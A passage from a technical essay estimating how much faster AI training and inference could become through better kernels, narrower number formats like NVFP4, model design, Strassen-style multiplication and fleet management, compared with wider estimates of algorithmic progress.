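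| *KernelEvolve*, ad ranking | PyTorch | Up to 17× | – |

Most of these figures come from companies describing their own products or systems, and companies have little reason to publish attempts that gained nothing. The typical gain is probably smaller than the gains in the table.

### When a faster kernel changes nothing

Amdahl's law assumes that the parts of a program run one after another. When data transfers overlap with arithmetic, a step lasts as long as the slower of the two.

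Suppose a step overlaps 8 milliseconds of arithmetic with 10 milliseconds of data transfers. Doubling the speed of the arithmetic kernels would leave the step at 10 milliseconds, because the chip would wait longer for data. A profile would show the kernels running for 80 percent of the step, so applying Amdahl's law would wrongly give a speedup of 1.67. If the arithmetic took 12 milliseconds, doubling the kernels' speed would cut the step from 12 milliseconds to 10, a speedup of 1.2.

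Well-tuned training runs can be close to this point. In Nvidia's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fetching an expert's weights already took about as long as multiplying by them. Slow kernel launches and unbalanced pipeline stages can also cancel the gain from a faster kernel. Baseten found that a kernel that runs faster in isolation can slow the model down when it shares the chip with other work. Its agents therefore save a new kernel for reuse only after it passes a speed test in the complete system. OpenAI also checks its changes against the whole system.

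## Which changes raise the ceiling instead of approaching it?

Limits on kernel speed apply to a fixed computation in a fixed number format. Changing either one changes the limit, so a chip can become faster at a task even if its kernels had no headroom left. But the results change too, so someone has to check whether the model is still as good.

### What a narrower format changes

Halving the bits per number halves the bytes a chip has to move and roughly doubles its peak throughput, which raises both limits in the roofline model. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Abecassis, Agrusa and colleagues, 2025) lists the peaks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips relative to BF16. I have added the average storage per number, including the scale factors explained below.

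| Format | Numbers per scale factor | Bits per number, with scale | GB200 peak | GB300 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | – | 16 | 1× | 1× |
| MXFP8 | 32 | 8.25 | 2× | 2× |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 4.25 | 4× | 6× |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 4.5 | 4× | 6× |

In decode, saving bytes matters more than the extra arithmetic speed. Storing the 70-billion-parameter model's weights in NVFP4 instead of FP8 shrinks them to 39 gigabytes, which raises the limit for a single user from 114 tokens per second to about 203.

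A 4-bit number can take only 15 values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Block scaling makes these usable by giving each small block of numbers its own multiplier, or scale. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, the scale is 0.02, and the chip stores 0.12 as 6. It stores 0.045 as 2, which stands for 0.04. But if the block also contains a 12, the scale has to be 2, and every number below 0.5 becomes zero. Smaller blocks limit this damage, which is one reason NVFP4 uses 16 numbers per block where MXFP4 uses 32.

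MXFP4 scales can only be powers of two, so rounding a scale up can leave the values 4 and 6 unused. NVFP4 stores each scale as an 8-bit floating-point number and adds one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix.

### What has to stay in higher precision

Training diverged when Abecassis and colleagues put every linear layer into 4 bits. The last few layers caused the divergence because they need a wider range and finer steps than the format offers. Nvidia's recipe therefore keeps about 15 percent of the linear layers in a higher-precision format, most of them at the end of the network. Attention, normalization and the output layer also stay in 16 or 32 bits. The main copy of the weights does too, because a training step often changes a weight by far less than the gap between two 4-bit values.

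The recipe also reduces the rounding error in the layers that do use 4 bits. Ordinary rounding always turns 2.2 into 2, so small gradients can be wrong in the same direction step after step. Stochastic rounding rounds 2.2 down to 2 in 80 percent of cases and up to 3 in the other 20 percent, so the average is correct. Before computing the weight gradients, the software mixes each group of 16 numbers by adding and subtracting them in a fixed pattern. This spreads a lone 12 over the group as sixteen contributions of size 3. Both inputs go through the same mixing, so it cancels out in the product. Weights share scales in blocks of 16 by 16, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.

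A 12-billion-parameter model trained with this recipe on 10 trillion tokens had a validation loss within 1 percent of an FP8 model's for most of the run, and slightly more than 1.5 percent higher at the end. It scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, and the FP8 model scored 62.62 percent. Its coding average was lower, at 56.7 percent against 59.5 percent, but that difference may be noise.

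On an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4 training ended with a loss 2.5 percent above BF16's, and NVFP4 training ended 1.5 percent above it. MXFP4 needed 36 percent more training tokens to match NVFP4. Closing NVFP4's own gap with BF16 would presumably take at least as many extra tokens, which would use up a good part of the speedup. Switching to BF16 for the last stretch of training reduces the gap with less extra compute.

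### From DeepSeek-V3 to Nemotron 3 Ultra

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 in 2024, and Nvidia based the FP8 model in its comparison partly on DeepSeek's method. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers the largest 4-bit training run described in detail so far. Nvidia trained a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. It kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers in higher precision, along with the attention projections and several other parts.

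Training a second model entirely in BF16 for comparison would have cost too much, so Nvidia took the model as it stood after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched everything to BF16 and trained each copy on another 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit run's training loss was less than 0.4 percent higher than that of the BF16 copies. This probably understates how much 4-bit training raises the loss, because 74 billion tokens is less than half a percent of the run, and a model trained in BF16 from the start might have ended up better. The gap shrank to 0.03 percent in the third test, but training became unstable around then in both formats, so that figure is poor evidence that the gap disappears.

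### Faster training with a lower MFU

Suppose a BF16 run has an MFU of 40 percent and spends 70 percent of each step on matrix multiplication. On a GB200, Pedersen and colleagues measured multiplications 1.8 times as fast in FP8 and 3.4 times as fast in NVFP4. If the rest of the step stays the same, and the NVFP4 run leaves 15 percent of its multiplications in BF16, the results are:

| Format of the multiplications | Time per step | Training speed | MFU |
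|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.00 | 1.00× | 40% |
| FP8 | 0.69 | 1.45× | 29% |
| NVFP4, with 15% in BF16 | 0.58 | 1.72× | 25% |

MFU here uses the effective peak for each mix of formats, and it falls because that peak rises faster than the speed. In the NVFP4 run, the chip spends more than half of each step on work other than multiplication. Even infinitely fast multiplication would make the original run only 3.3 times as fast.

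In practice, the gain from the last halving can be much smaller than in this example. Nemotron 3 Super gained 4 percent from it on GB300s. Engineers therefore also look for speedups outside the main multiplications. For a 2026 benchmark, NVIDIA switched DeepSeek-V3's router from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic and merged several of the router's kernels, which together made those kernels five times as fast.

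### How many halvings are left?

Number formats have halved in size twice, from 16 bits to 4, and could halve twice more before reaching 1 bit. A 2-bit format with NVFP4's block size would need 2.5 bits per number including the scale, so it would reduce bytes relative to NVFP4 by a factor of 1.8 rather than 2.

Researchers disagree about how far below 4 bits a model can usefully go. *QuEST* (2025) describes a method that trains models stably with 1-bit numbers, but 4 bits gave slightly better results than 3 with the same resources, and clearly better results than wider formats. *ParetoQ* (2025), however, finds that when using fewer bits makes room for more parameters, 2-bit and 3-bit models often beat 4-bit ones, while 1-bit models lose a lot of accuracy. If that holds for large models, the number of bits could be halved once more, from 4 to 2.

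The estimates for training are less favorable. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) estimates that the best balance of cost and performance lies between 4 and 8 bits and rises with the computing budget. *Quartet* (2025) concludes that 4-bit training might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3.

Much depends on whether a larger model or more data can make up for the rounding. The Quartet formula assumes so, because it treats low precision as a cut in the effective number of parameters and tokens. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, add two error terms that never shrink:

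loss = (A(ρₙN)^−α + B(ρ_dD)^−β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. ρₙ and ρ_d reduce N and D to their effective values. ε_f and ε_b are the lasting errors from rounding in the forward and backward passes, and E is the loss that remains however large the model is. The other letters are fitted constants.

A toy example shows how rounding can cause an error that more training doesn't fix. Suppose the best value of a weight is 0.25, but the format allows only 0 and 1, so the best available choice is 0. Training keeps a precise copy of the weight and adjusts it using the error at the rounded value, so the copy drifts back and forth across the rounding boundary. The rounded weight repeats 1, 0, 0, 0 forever, and its average squared error is three times what it would be if the weight stayed at 0.

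On models not used for fitting, the new formula's squared error was 1.6 to 11 times smaller than the Quartet formula's. The new formula also implies a different choice of precision for large runs. If NVFP4 multiplies three times as fast as BF16 and MXFP8 1.8 times as fast, the forward pass should use MXFP8 instead of NVFP4 in runs above about 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the backward pass should do the same above about 5 × 10²² FLOPs. Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train, so by this formula Nvidia should have used MXFP8 for both passes.

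That is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 0.9 billion parameters and no run used more than about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. But Nvidia's tests give some support to the idea of a lasting error. The gap just after the three switches to BF16 was 0.27, 0.28 and 0.25 percent, so it hardly changed over 11 trillion tokens.

Kim and colleagues suggest a compromise for medium budgets, using 8 bits in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. The backward pass does two thirds of the arithmetic, and its lasting error is about half as large. At the same assumed speeds, the multiplications would run about 2.5 times as fast as in BF16, compared with 3 times for 4 bits throughout.

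### Models that need fewer bytes

Changing the model can save more than changing the format, especially in decode, where each user's KV cache takes up so much of the memory bandwidth. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, each attention layer has 64 query heads but only two sets of keys and values, which the query heads share. With a context of a million tokens, stored in 16 bits, sharing has this effect on one layer:

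| | One set per query head | Two shared sets |
|---|---|---|
| Cache for one user | 32.8 GB | 1.0 GB |
| Time to read it at 8 TB/s | 4.1 ms | 0.13 ms |

DeepSeek-V3 compresses its keys and values, which leaves less cache to read. Sparse attention also reduces reading, by having each token attend to only a selection of the earlier ones. A layer that selects 2,048 tokens out of 131,072 reads one sixty-fourth of the cache, plus whatever it needs to make the selection. The full cache usually still has to be stored, so sparse attention does less than compression to make room for more users.

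Many of Nemotron 3 Ultra's layers are Mamba layers, which have no such cache and instead summarize all earlier text in a fixed-size block of numbers. Based on the model's dimensions, that block takes about 4.2 megabytes per layer at 16 bits per number, as much as one of the model's attention layers needs for 4,096 tokens. A Mamba layer therefore uses more memory than an attention layer for shorter texts, but about 1/240 as much at a million tokens.

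Nvidia also designed the experts to reduce data movement. Before sending a token to its experts, the model compresses it from 8,192 numbers to 2,048, which cuts both the size of each expert's matrices and the traffic per expert to a quarter. Nvidia uses the saving to send each token to 22 of the 512 experts in a layer. The dimensions of the expert matrices, 2,048 and 5,120, are both multiples of 256, so common tile sizes cover them without padding.

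*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that its model has 5.9 times the throughput of GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times that of Qwen3.5, at similar accuracy, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of 64,000. All four models ran in NVFP4 on GB200s. Nemotron has more active parameters than any of the other three, so its advantage can't come from doing less arithmetic in the weight matrices. Part of it may come from software, because Nvidia ran Nemotron on its own TensorRT-LLM and the others on vLLM.

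### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that the usual way of multiplying matrices does more multiplications than necessary. If one cuts each matrix into four blocks, the usual method needs eight block multiplications and Strassen's needs seven. It multiplies sums and differences of blocks, chosen so that the unwanted terms cancel. Two of the seven products are

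M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) and M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂

Adding them gives A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, which is the top right block of the answer. The method saves a multiplication by reusing M₅ in another block.

Applying the method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to use 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Researchers then extended the result to real numbers, which neural networks use. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues reduced the additions and other simple operations in the 48-multiplication method from 315 to 204 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive 4x4x4:48 algorithms into practice* (2026). The best version with 49 multiplications needs 156.

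That exchange is a poor one on a GPU. For matrices of 16,384 by 16,384, one block multiplication takes at least 0.14 milliseconds on an H100. If each of the 48 additional operations reads two blocks from memory and writes one, together they take 1.4 milliseconds, ten times that minimum. Fusing the operations would reduce this time, but the exchange removes only 2 percent of the multiplications.

Strassen's original method saves more, but it too needs large matrices. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) notes that it needs fewer operations than the usual method from a size of 16, yet earlier programs for CPUs and GPUs became faster only at sizes between about 900 and 20,000. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FalconGEMM*, derive a break-even condition from the extra memory traffic. For square BF16 matrices and one level of Strassen, it simplifies to

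N > 52 × ridge point

whereas an ordinary multiplication is compute-bound from 3 times the ridge point. The break-even size is about 15,000 on an H100. On an H20, which has slightly more memory bandwidth but only 15 percent of the arithmetic speed, it is about 1,900.

On the H20, FalconGEMM was about 7.5 percent faster than the best standard libraries in both BF16 and FP8, averaged over matrix shapes from real models. Its reported throughput sometimes exceeded the chip's peak because Zhu and colleagues count the FLOPs that standard matrix multiplication would need. Utilization counted this way could in principle reach 114 percent with one level of Strassen.

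*Beyond Accuracy* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested Strassen's method with 8-bit integers on the H20 and H100. On the H20, it cut the time of a matrix multiplication by 8 to 11 percent and raised the throughput of a full serving system by 1.2 to 5.6 percent. Only an earlier version of the kernels was tested on the H100. That version typically took 7.5 percent less time than ordinary kernels on the H20, but 1.32 times as long on the H100. Better tuning could reduce that loss but would gain little over ordinary kernels, because eight half-size multiplications take at least 1.10 times as long as one full-size multiplication on the H100. The seven that Strassen's method needs would therefore take at least 0.96 times as long, before counting its additions.

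The rows of the input matrix are tokens, so Strassen's sums mix tokens that should not affect one another. Exact arithmetic cancels the mixing, but rounding in FP8 leaves traces of it. In tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues replaced text that came after the point being scored. This changed the chosen answer on 4 to 10 percent of the questions with FalconGEMM and two repaired FP8 versions of fast multiplication, but on none with an ordinary FP8 kernel. Integers avoid the problem because their sums don't round, but they can only go up to 63 instead of 127, to leave room for those sums.

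### Installed chips and new silicon

Some of these gains are available on chips that companies already own. An H100 can multiply in FP8. It has no 4-bit tensor cores, but it can store weights in 4 bits and expand them before multiplying. This speeds up decode but not training. Models with smaller caches run on any of these chips, but someone has to train them first. Fast 4-bit multiplication requires Blackwell, and Strassen's method would need dedicated circuits to approach its theoretical saving.

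A modest hardware revision can make training noticeably faster, as the step from the GB200 to the GB300 shows. MLPerf Training 6.0, a benchmark round from June 2026, measured how long systems took to train models to a set quality. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that GB300s were up to 1.6 times as fast as the same number of GB200s, and attributes the gain to faster 4-bit arithmetic, more memory and a higher power limit.

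Faster arithmetic can't account for all of that speedup, since the GB300's 4-bit peak is only 1.5 times as high and its 8-bit and 16-bit peaks are the same. More memory lets engineers avoid recomputation and split a model over fewer GPUs, and more power lets the chip hold a higher clock speed. Newer software may also have contributed, because NVIDIA's chart comparing the two chips includes results from the previous benchmark round, which ran on older software.

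In Nvidia's June tables, which used current software on both chips, the GB300 was only about 1.3 times as fast as the older chip at training DeepSeek-V3 in FP8. Both chips have the same advertised peak, so the new silicon raised the share of that peak that a program could reach, from 26 to 33 percent.

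## How large a gain do the measured gaps allow in total?

With the same model, number format and chips, better software could make a well-tuned training run about 1.5 times as fast and a poorly tuned one two to three times as fast. A company that also loses much of its chip time to failures and idle periods could get up to about five times as much training from the same chips. Published estimates of how far AI software as a whole could improve go as high as a factor of a trillion, but nearly all of that would have to come from better algorithms and data.

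### A budget for the training step

A run at 40 percent MFU would be 2.5 times as fast at 100 percent, but no program can reach that. About 60 percent is a more realistic limit for a dense model on H100s. The fastest 16-bit multiplications measured on that chip run at 80 percent of peak. If multiplications at that speed take up three quarters of the time in each step, slightly more than in Llama 3 405B, MFU is 0.75 × 0.80, or 60 percent. The run could then be 1.5 times as fast as at 40 percent. Matching the 54 percent that Llama 3 405B reached in tests would make it 1.35 times as fast.

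A run at 20 percent utilization would go twice as fast at 40 percent and three times as fast at 60 percent. Doubling looks feasible for a mixture-of-experts model in BF16, since Nvidia's test of DeepSeek-V3 reached 38 percent, though that test used only 256 GPUs and forced an even spread of tokens across the experts. Tripling would require such a model to use the chip as well as the best dense models do, which no published test has shown.

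The practical limit is lower in FP8. NVIDIA reports up to 1,960 TFLOP/s for Llama 3.1 405B on the GB200, which is 39 percent of the FP8 peak if the run used FP8. The later GB300 test reached 50 percent. The record for DeepSeek-V3 is 33 percent, so an FP8 run of a similar model at 20 percent would be about 1.7 times as fast if it matched that record.

Using the wrong peak can double these figures. OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2026) lists 720 PFLOP/s in FP8 for a rack of 72 GPUs, or 10,000 TFLOP/s each, but that figure assumes sparsity. The DeepSeek-V3 record seems to leave a headroom of 6.1 against that peak, compared with 3.0 against the peak without sparsity.

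A faulty FLOP formula can instead make headroom look smaller than it is. Pedersen and colleagues describe jobs at Nvidia for which the software reported an MFU of 24.5 percent because it counted every layer as attention plus a dense layer, though the model mixed several kinds of layer. After the correction, the software reported about 18 percent for runs of a similar model. Reaching 40 percent from there would take a 2.2-fold speedup, rather than the 1.6-fold speedup implied by the faulty figure.

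### Which gains multiply

To find the total gain within a step, add the time saved on each part rather than multiplying the speedups. Suppose a step has 60 milliseconds of matrix multiplication, 25 of smaller operations and 15 of waiting for data. Making the multiplications 1.25 times as fast saves 12 milliseconds, and making the smaller operations twice as fast saves 12.5. Together these savings make the step 1.32 times as fast, whereas multiplying the speedups would give 2.5. Removing the waiting as well would make the step 1.65 times as fast, but faster arithmetic leaves less computation time to overlap with data transfers, so the three savings may not all be available at once.

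Gains at different levels multiply, because a faster step helps during every hour that a job runs and better recovery from failures adds hours. The table combines three levels for two hypothetical companies. The first has a training run like Meta's for Llama 3 and schedules its fleet as well as Google does. The second trains a mixture-of-experts model, loses time at the rate Beam did, and leaves 30 percent of its chips without a job.

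| Level | Low case | Gain | High case | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFU within the step | 40% to 54% | 1.35× | 20% to 60% | 3.0× |
| Time spent on steps that count | 90% to 97% | 1.08× | 77% to 97% | 1.26× |
| Chips assigned to jobs | 95%, unchanged | 1.0× | 70% to 95% | 1.36× |
| Average over all chips and hours | 34% to 50% | 1.5× | 11% to 55% | 5.1× |

Both cases assume that every chip does the same kind of training and that the company has useful work for any chips it frees up. Existing systems have reached each of the low case's targets, though no single system has reached them all. The high case depends on a mixture-of-experts model reaching 60 percent, which is unproven. At 40 percent, the total gain falls to 3.4.

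The MFU in such a table must be measured during steady running. Beam's 18 percent average already includes the slow steps after restarts, so combining it with a separate gain from faster recovery would count part of that loss twice.

### Management and kernels

A fleet that averages under 20 percent of peak can often gain more from better management than from better kernels. For example, a company's jobs might reach 40 percent MFU while its fleet averages only 19 percent, because the jobs hold 70 percent of the chips and make lasting progress for 69 percent of the time they hold them. Raising those two shares to 95 and 97 percent would give the company 1.9 times as much training, compared with 1.5 times from raising the jobs' MFU to 60 percent.

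Even when few chips are idle, many jobs run far below what existing software can do. Pedersen and colleagues examined 608 jobs, all using Megatron-LM on H100s. Excluding a group with a known formula error, average MFU ranged from 12 to 35 percent depending on the number of GPUs. The jobs had access to much the same kernels, so most of the difference must come from the models, settings and mistakes. Raising Nvidia's fleet average from 20 percent into the 35–50 percent range that Pedersen and colleagues call healthy would yield 1.75 to 2.5 times as much training. Some of the models probably can't reach that range, so the true gain would be smaller.

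### A separate budget for decode

Decode needs its own budget because memory or network bandwidth usually limits it. Measured against those limits, the headroom in the best-documented systems is modest:

| System | Share of its bandwidth limit | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI's kernels, small model, one user | about 65% | 1.5× |
| DeepSeek's service, early 2025 | about 44% (network) | 2.3× |
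| TileRT, one user | 32% | 3.1× |

Real memory and networks fall short of their specified speeds, which lowers these figures to about 1.4, 1.8 and 2.9.

Services with older software can gain more. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis tests in which throughput per GPU doubled at some speeds per user between October 2025 and February 2026, as Nvidia improved its inference library. In July, Digital Citizen reported that software changes had, within a few months, quadrupled the tokens per megawatt from unchanged GB200 systems running DeepSeek-R1. Nvidia simulated more than 250,000 configurations and found 38 major improvements, using about 1.4 million GPU-hours for the search. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $2.8 million, a small sum for a provider with tens of thousands of GPUs. Nvidia says that more than 90 percent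 of the improvements also apply to other models.

Training and decode gains save time on different work, so they don't multiply. If a company divides its chip time equally between the two and makes training 1.5 times as fast and decode 2.5 times as fast, the same work takes 53 percent of the original time. That is an overall speedup of about 1.9 times, compared with the 3.75 times that multiplying the two gains would give.

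### Byrnes and the twentyfold estimate

How much such work has contributed to AI progress is disputed. In the first version of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimated the gain from system optimizations at up to 20 times. This category was broader than utilization, as it included FlashAttention, better ways of dividing work among chips, and narrower number formats.

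A commenter replied that the right figure was about 2. They said that MFU in well-known runs had varied less than twofold in six years, from 30 percent in 2019 to 55 percent in 2024, and that most optimization was "treading water against communication overhead as clusters grow larger". The actual spread is somewhat wider, because the commenter's list starts with a single-GPU test and measures Llama 4's 8-bit training against a 16-bit peak. But the commenter was right that MFU has stayed roughly flat, since correcting for these problems doesn't reveal an upward trend.

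MFU can stay flat even when optimization achieves a lot. Suppose a step takes 100 milliseconds at 40 percent MFU, so its arithmetic would take 40 milliseconds at peak speed and the other 60 are lost. A new chip doubles the peak speed and changes nothing else. The arithmetic would now take 20 milliseconds, so the step takes 80 and MFU drops to 25 percent. To return to 40 percent, engineers must cut the lost time from 60 milliseconds to 30, which shortens the step to 50. Their work makes the new chip 1.6 times as fast, but someone comparing yearly MFU figures would see 40 percent before and after.

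Nvidia's software achieved gains of this kind, making unchanged H100s and GB300s 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast. Such work has to offset slow kernel launches, which can matter more on newer chips, as well as growing communication overhead.

Byrnes largely accepted the objection. In his revised essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he compares the work to the Red Queen's race, in which one has to run to stay in place. He now limits the factor of 20 to a comparison with a "sufficiently early slapdash implementation" on the same hardware, and suggests perhaps 3 for improvements made after the easy ones are gone. He also argues that such gains can't keep compounding, because utilization can't exceed 100 percent and a number can't be stored in fewer than 1 bit.

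The revised figures fit the evidence better. In Nvidia's tests on the GB300, training software written in JAX became nearly ten times as fast in six months, so a factor of 20 from a very poor start is believable. A factor of 3 is higher than the 1.5 to 1.6 that Nvidia gained with already well-tuned software, but is possible for a run that starts at 20 percent.

Byrnes also warns against counting the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was making training about four times as efficient each year. Byrnes suspects that the guess includes cases in which a company buys more chips, its utilization falls from 60 to 40 percent, and engineers bring it back to 60. The recovery is a real 1.5-fold gain, but if the company doubled its chips, its useful computing only doubled overall. Multiplying the growth in chips by the recovery would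 wrongly give a threefold increase.

### What a training contest measured

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Because the chips never changed, gains from doing less arithmetic can be separated from gains from doing it faster.

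Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) estimates the training FLOPs of each record and finds that nearly all of the speedup came from reducing that number. Everything else, including better utilization, contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The contest started from well-optimized code, which left less room for these other gains.

The 1.1 is a net figure, so it may include larger gains that were partly offset. METR credits one record's switch to FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing attention kernels, with a 30 percent speedup, and Byrnes mentions another 9 percent from updating PyTorch. If both changes had only raised throughput, together they would have contributed a factor of 1.4. But part of the FlexAttention gain may have come from skipping some attention arithmetic. Later changes may also have lowered utilization, because fixed delays take up a larger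 share of the time when there is less arithmetic to do.

Gundlach also looks at the period before the contest. Training GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000, and a 2024 replication cost $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of 10 to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to fewer FLOPs, which leaves a factor of about 2.25 for better utilization and similar gains. But the hardware factor uses 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100, which is twice its 16-bit peak. The replication probably used 16-bit arithmetic, in which case the hardware factor is about 5.5 and utilization and similar gains account for a factor of about 4. Gundlach warns that some inputs could be off by a factor of four, so the gain over this period could be negligible or large.

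### Compared with twelve orders of magnitude

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, estimates that better software could make AI training about 12 orders of magnitude (a trillion times) more efficient before reaching physical limits, with a range of 9 to 15. It starts from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOPs. If a future model needs 10²⁹ FLOPs to reach similar ability, matching human efficiency would save 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 more for improvements on the way humans learn.

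Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) itemizes those further gains:

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| More training data than a lifetime provides | 10–100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3–10 |
| Better data | 3–300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10 |
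| Better learning algorithms | 3–30 |
| Better coordination between minds | 3–10 |

Multiplying these factors gives a gain of about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, though Forethought lowers the upper end to 10 because some of the factors may overlap. None of them concerns hardware utilization. Faster kernels wouldn't count, because Forethought measures efficiency in FLOPs and a faster kernel does the same number of FLOPs in less time.

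Higher utilization can therefore only raise the estimate, and not by much. Going from 40 to 100 percent is a factor of 2.5, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. Reaching the realistic limit of 60 percent adds 0.18, and the fivefold high case adds 0.7. A number format with four times the peak throughput, at 100 percent utilization, would raise the gain from 0.4 to 1.0. Forethought's figures are speculative, but the comparison doesn't depend on their precision. If the true room for improvement were 6 orders of magnitude instead of 12, a gain of 0.4 orders of magnitude would still be only a fifteenth of it.

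A small one-time gain could still speed up research. In Forethought's model of automated AI research, using the middle values of its assumptions, the pace of software progress is proportional to research input raised to the power of 0.6. If the AI researchers and their experiments both had 2.5 times as much usable computing, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast.

### What drives the rest

In a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. At tenfold a year, a one-time 2.5-fold gain in utilization equals about five months of progress. Ho attributes most software progress to better data and to a few algorithms whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Like Forethought, Ho measures progress in training compute, so the estimate excludes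 gains in utilization.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the main example of such an algorithm. In small experiments that Ho cites, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues start from an earlier estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a factor of 100 at small scale, and trace much of the rest to algorithms whose efficiency gains grow with scale. Their evidence for large runs is extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude.

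Because of this dependence on scale, gains from algorithms and gains from utilization are harder to separate than the arithmetic implies. An algorithm that helps only in huge runs is of little use unless engineers can carry out those runs. Gundlach argues that FlashAttention and better parallelism matter mostly because they make larger models practical, not because they lower the cost of existing ones. Adding up speedups on a fixed model leaves out that benefit.

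### Why the gap reopens with each chip

A lab can raise a chip's utilization from 34 to 54 percent only once, and much of the tuning this takes no longer helps on the next chip.

Suppose each new chip has 2.5 times the peak speed of the last, starts at 34 percent of that peak and reaches 54 percent after a year. Software makes each chip about 1.6 times as fast during its life, but a fully tuned chip is only 2.5 times as fast as its fully tuned predecessor, the same as the increase in peak. Multiplying the software gains over three generations would give a factor of about 4, but utilization still ends at 54 percent because each new chip starts again at 34 percent.

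Companies still have good reason to switch to the GB200 before its software is ready. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much per GPU to own and run as an H100. An H100 at 54 percent of its BF16 peak does 534 TFLOP/s, so a GB200 has to do about 855 to match it per dollar, which is 34 percent of the GB200's peak. A buyer can therefore accept a large drop in utilization and still get the same compute per dollar, then get more as the software improves.

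AI systems that write kernels could shorten the period of low utilization, even if they can't raise the level it eventually reaches. If utilization climbs steadily from 34 to 54 percent over a year, it averages 44 percent. If the AI systems did the same tuning in a month, the first-year average would be about 53 percent, and the chip would do 1.2 times as much work that year. Over two years it would do 1.1 times as much, because utilization in the second year is 54 percent either way.
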